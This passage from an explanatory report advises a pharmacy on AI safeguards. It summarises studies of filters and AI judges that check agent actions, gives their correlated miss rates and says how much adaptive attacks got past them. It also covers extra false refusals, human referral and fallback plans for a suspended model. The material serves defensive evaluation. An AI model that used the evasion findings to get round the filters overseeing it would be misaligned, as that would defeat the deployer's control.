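| 0.014 (Yang's median for fixed rules with an AI judge) | 0.6% |
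| 0.43 (Yang's median for two AI judges) | 3.3% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% |

Yang studied filters that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. He tested 174 fixed text-matching rules and four AI judges on 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. Together they missed 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their mistakes were independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, about what would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Using a judge from another company made little difference, because its mistakes overlapped with those of the other judges.

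These results favour a filter that works differently from the provider's, but they do not guarantee that the two are independent. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but that does not prove there is none. Nobody adapted the harmful actions to get past the filters, as an attacker would. The rules also missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a subject they had not been written for, and a filter that misses that many is not much use even if it is independent.

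Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks to test seven safeguards around a small open model. The safeguards did not fail independently, largely because some harmful requests were easier to get answered whichever safeguard was used. Their strength also depended on the attack. The best safeguard let through 3% of requests under one method and 19% under another.

An extra filter also blocks more harmless requests. If the provider wrongly blocks 3% of customers' questions and the pharmacy's filter wrongly blocks 4%, up to 7% could go unanswered. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their safeguards together, they refused considerably more harmless requests than separate tests had predicted. The pharmacy should therefore test the whole combination, which would also show whether a change to one layer helps overall. Yang found that extra rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing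 that any group of three judges had missed.

Simple rules would probably suit the pharmacy better than a second AI judge. They could withhold any answer containing a dose above the maximum in the approved leaflet, and send every question about controlled drugs to a pharmacist. They won't recognise a disguised request, but they check facts that the provider's classifiers may not consider. They also change only when the pharmacy changes them, unlike a filter built on another hosted model.

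Sending a question to a pharmacist protects against harm only if a pharmacist reads it before any action is taken. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of harmful actions when referrals to a human counted as catches, and 9.8% when they didn't.

### If the model disappears overnight

Providers normally announce a model's retirement well in advance. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, after which requests to the old model fail. That is enough time to test a replacement properly, but deployers had less than five hours when Fable 5 was suspended in June.

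Anthropic's fallback feature takes effect only when a safety classifier declines a request, so it would not have kept the pharmacy's assistant running that night. Anthropic returns server errors to the developer unchanged, so the pharmacy has to write its own code to detect that a model is unavailable and switch to another.

The easiest backup is an older model from the same provider, because the software needs few changes. It would have worked in June, when Opus 4.8 remained available. But it wouldn't help if the provider closed the pharmacy's account or the provider's whole service failed. A model from another company covers those cases, though its guardrails may be much weaker or stricter. The pharmacy should prepare a system prompt for each backup and regularly run the full regression test on each model, since its behavior can change too. It should also make sure its usage limits on each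 backup are high enough to serve all its customers.

The last resort is to work without a model. Suppose the assistant handles 1,200 questions a day and the pharmacists have time for 200. An ordinary web page could cover opening hours and stock, a form could collect repeat-prescription requests, and the pharmacists could take urgent questions by phone. The pharmacy should rehearse this by switching the assistant off for a quiet morning a few times a year. If 300 people then phone with urgent questions, it will know it needs more staff on call.
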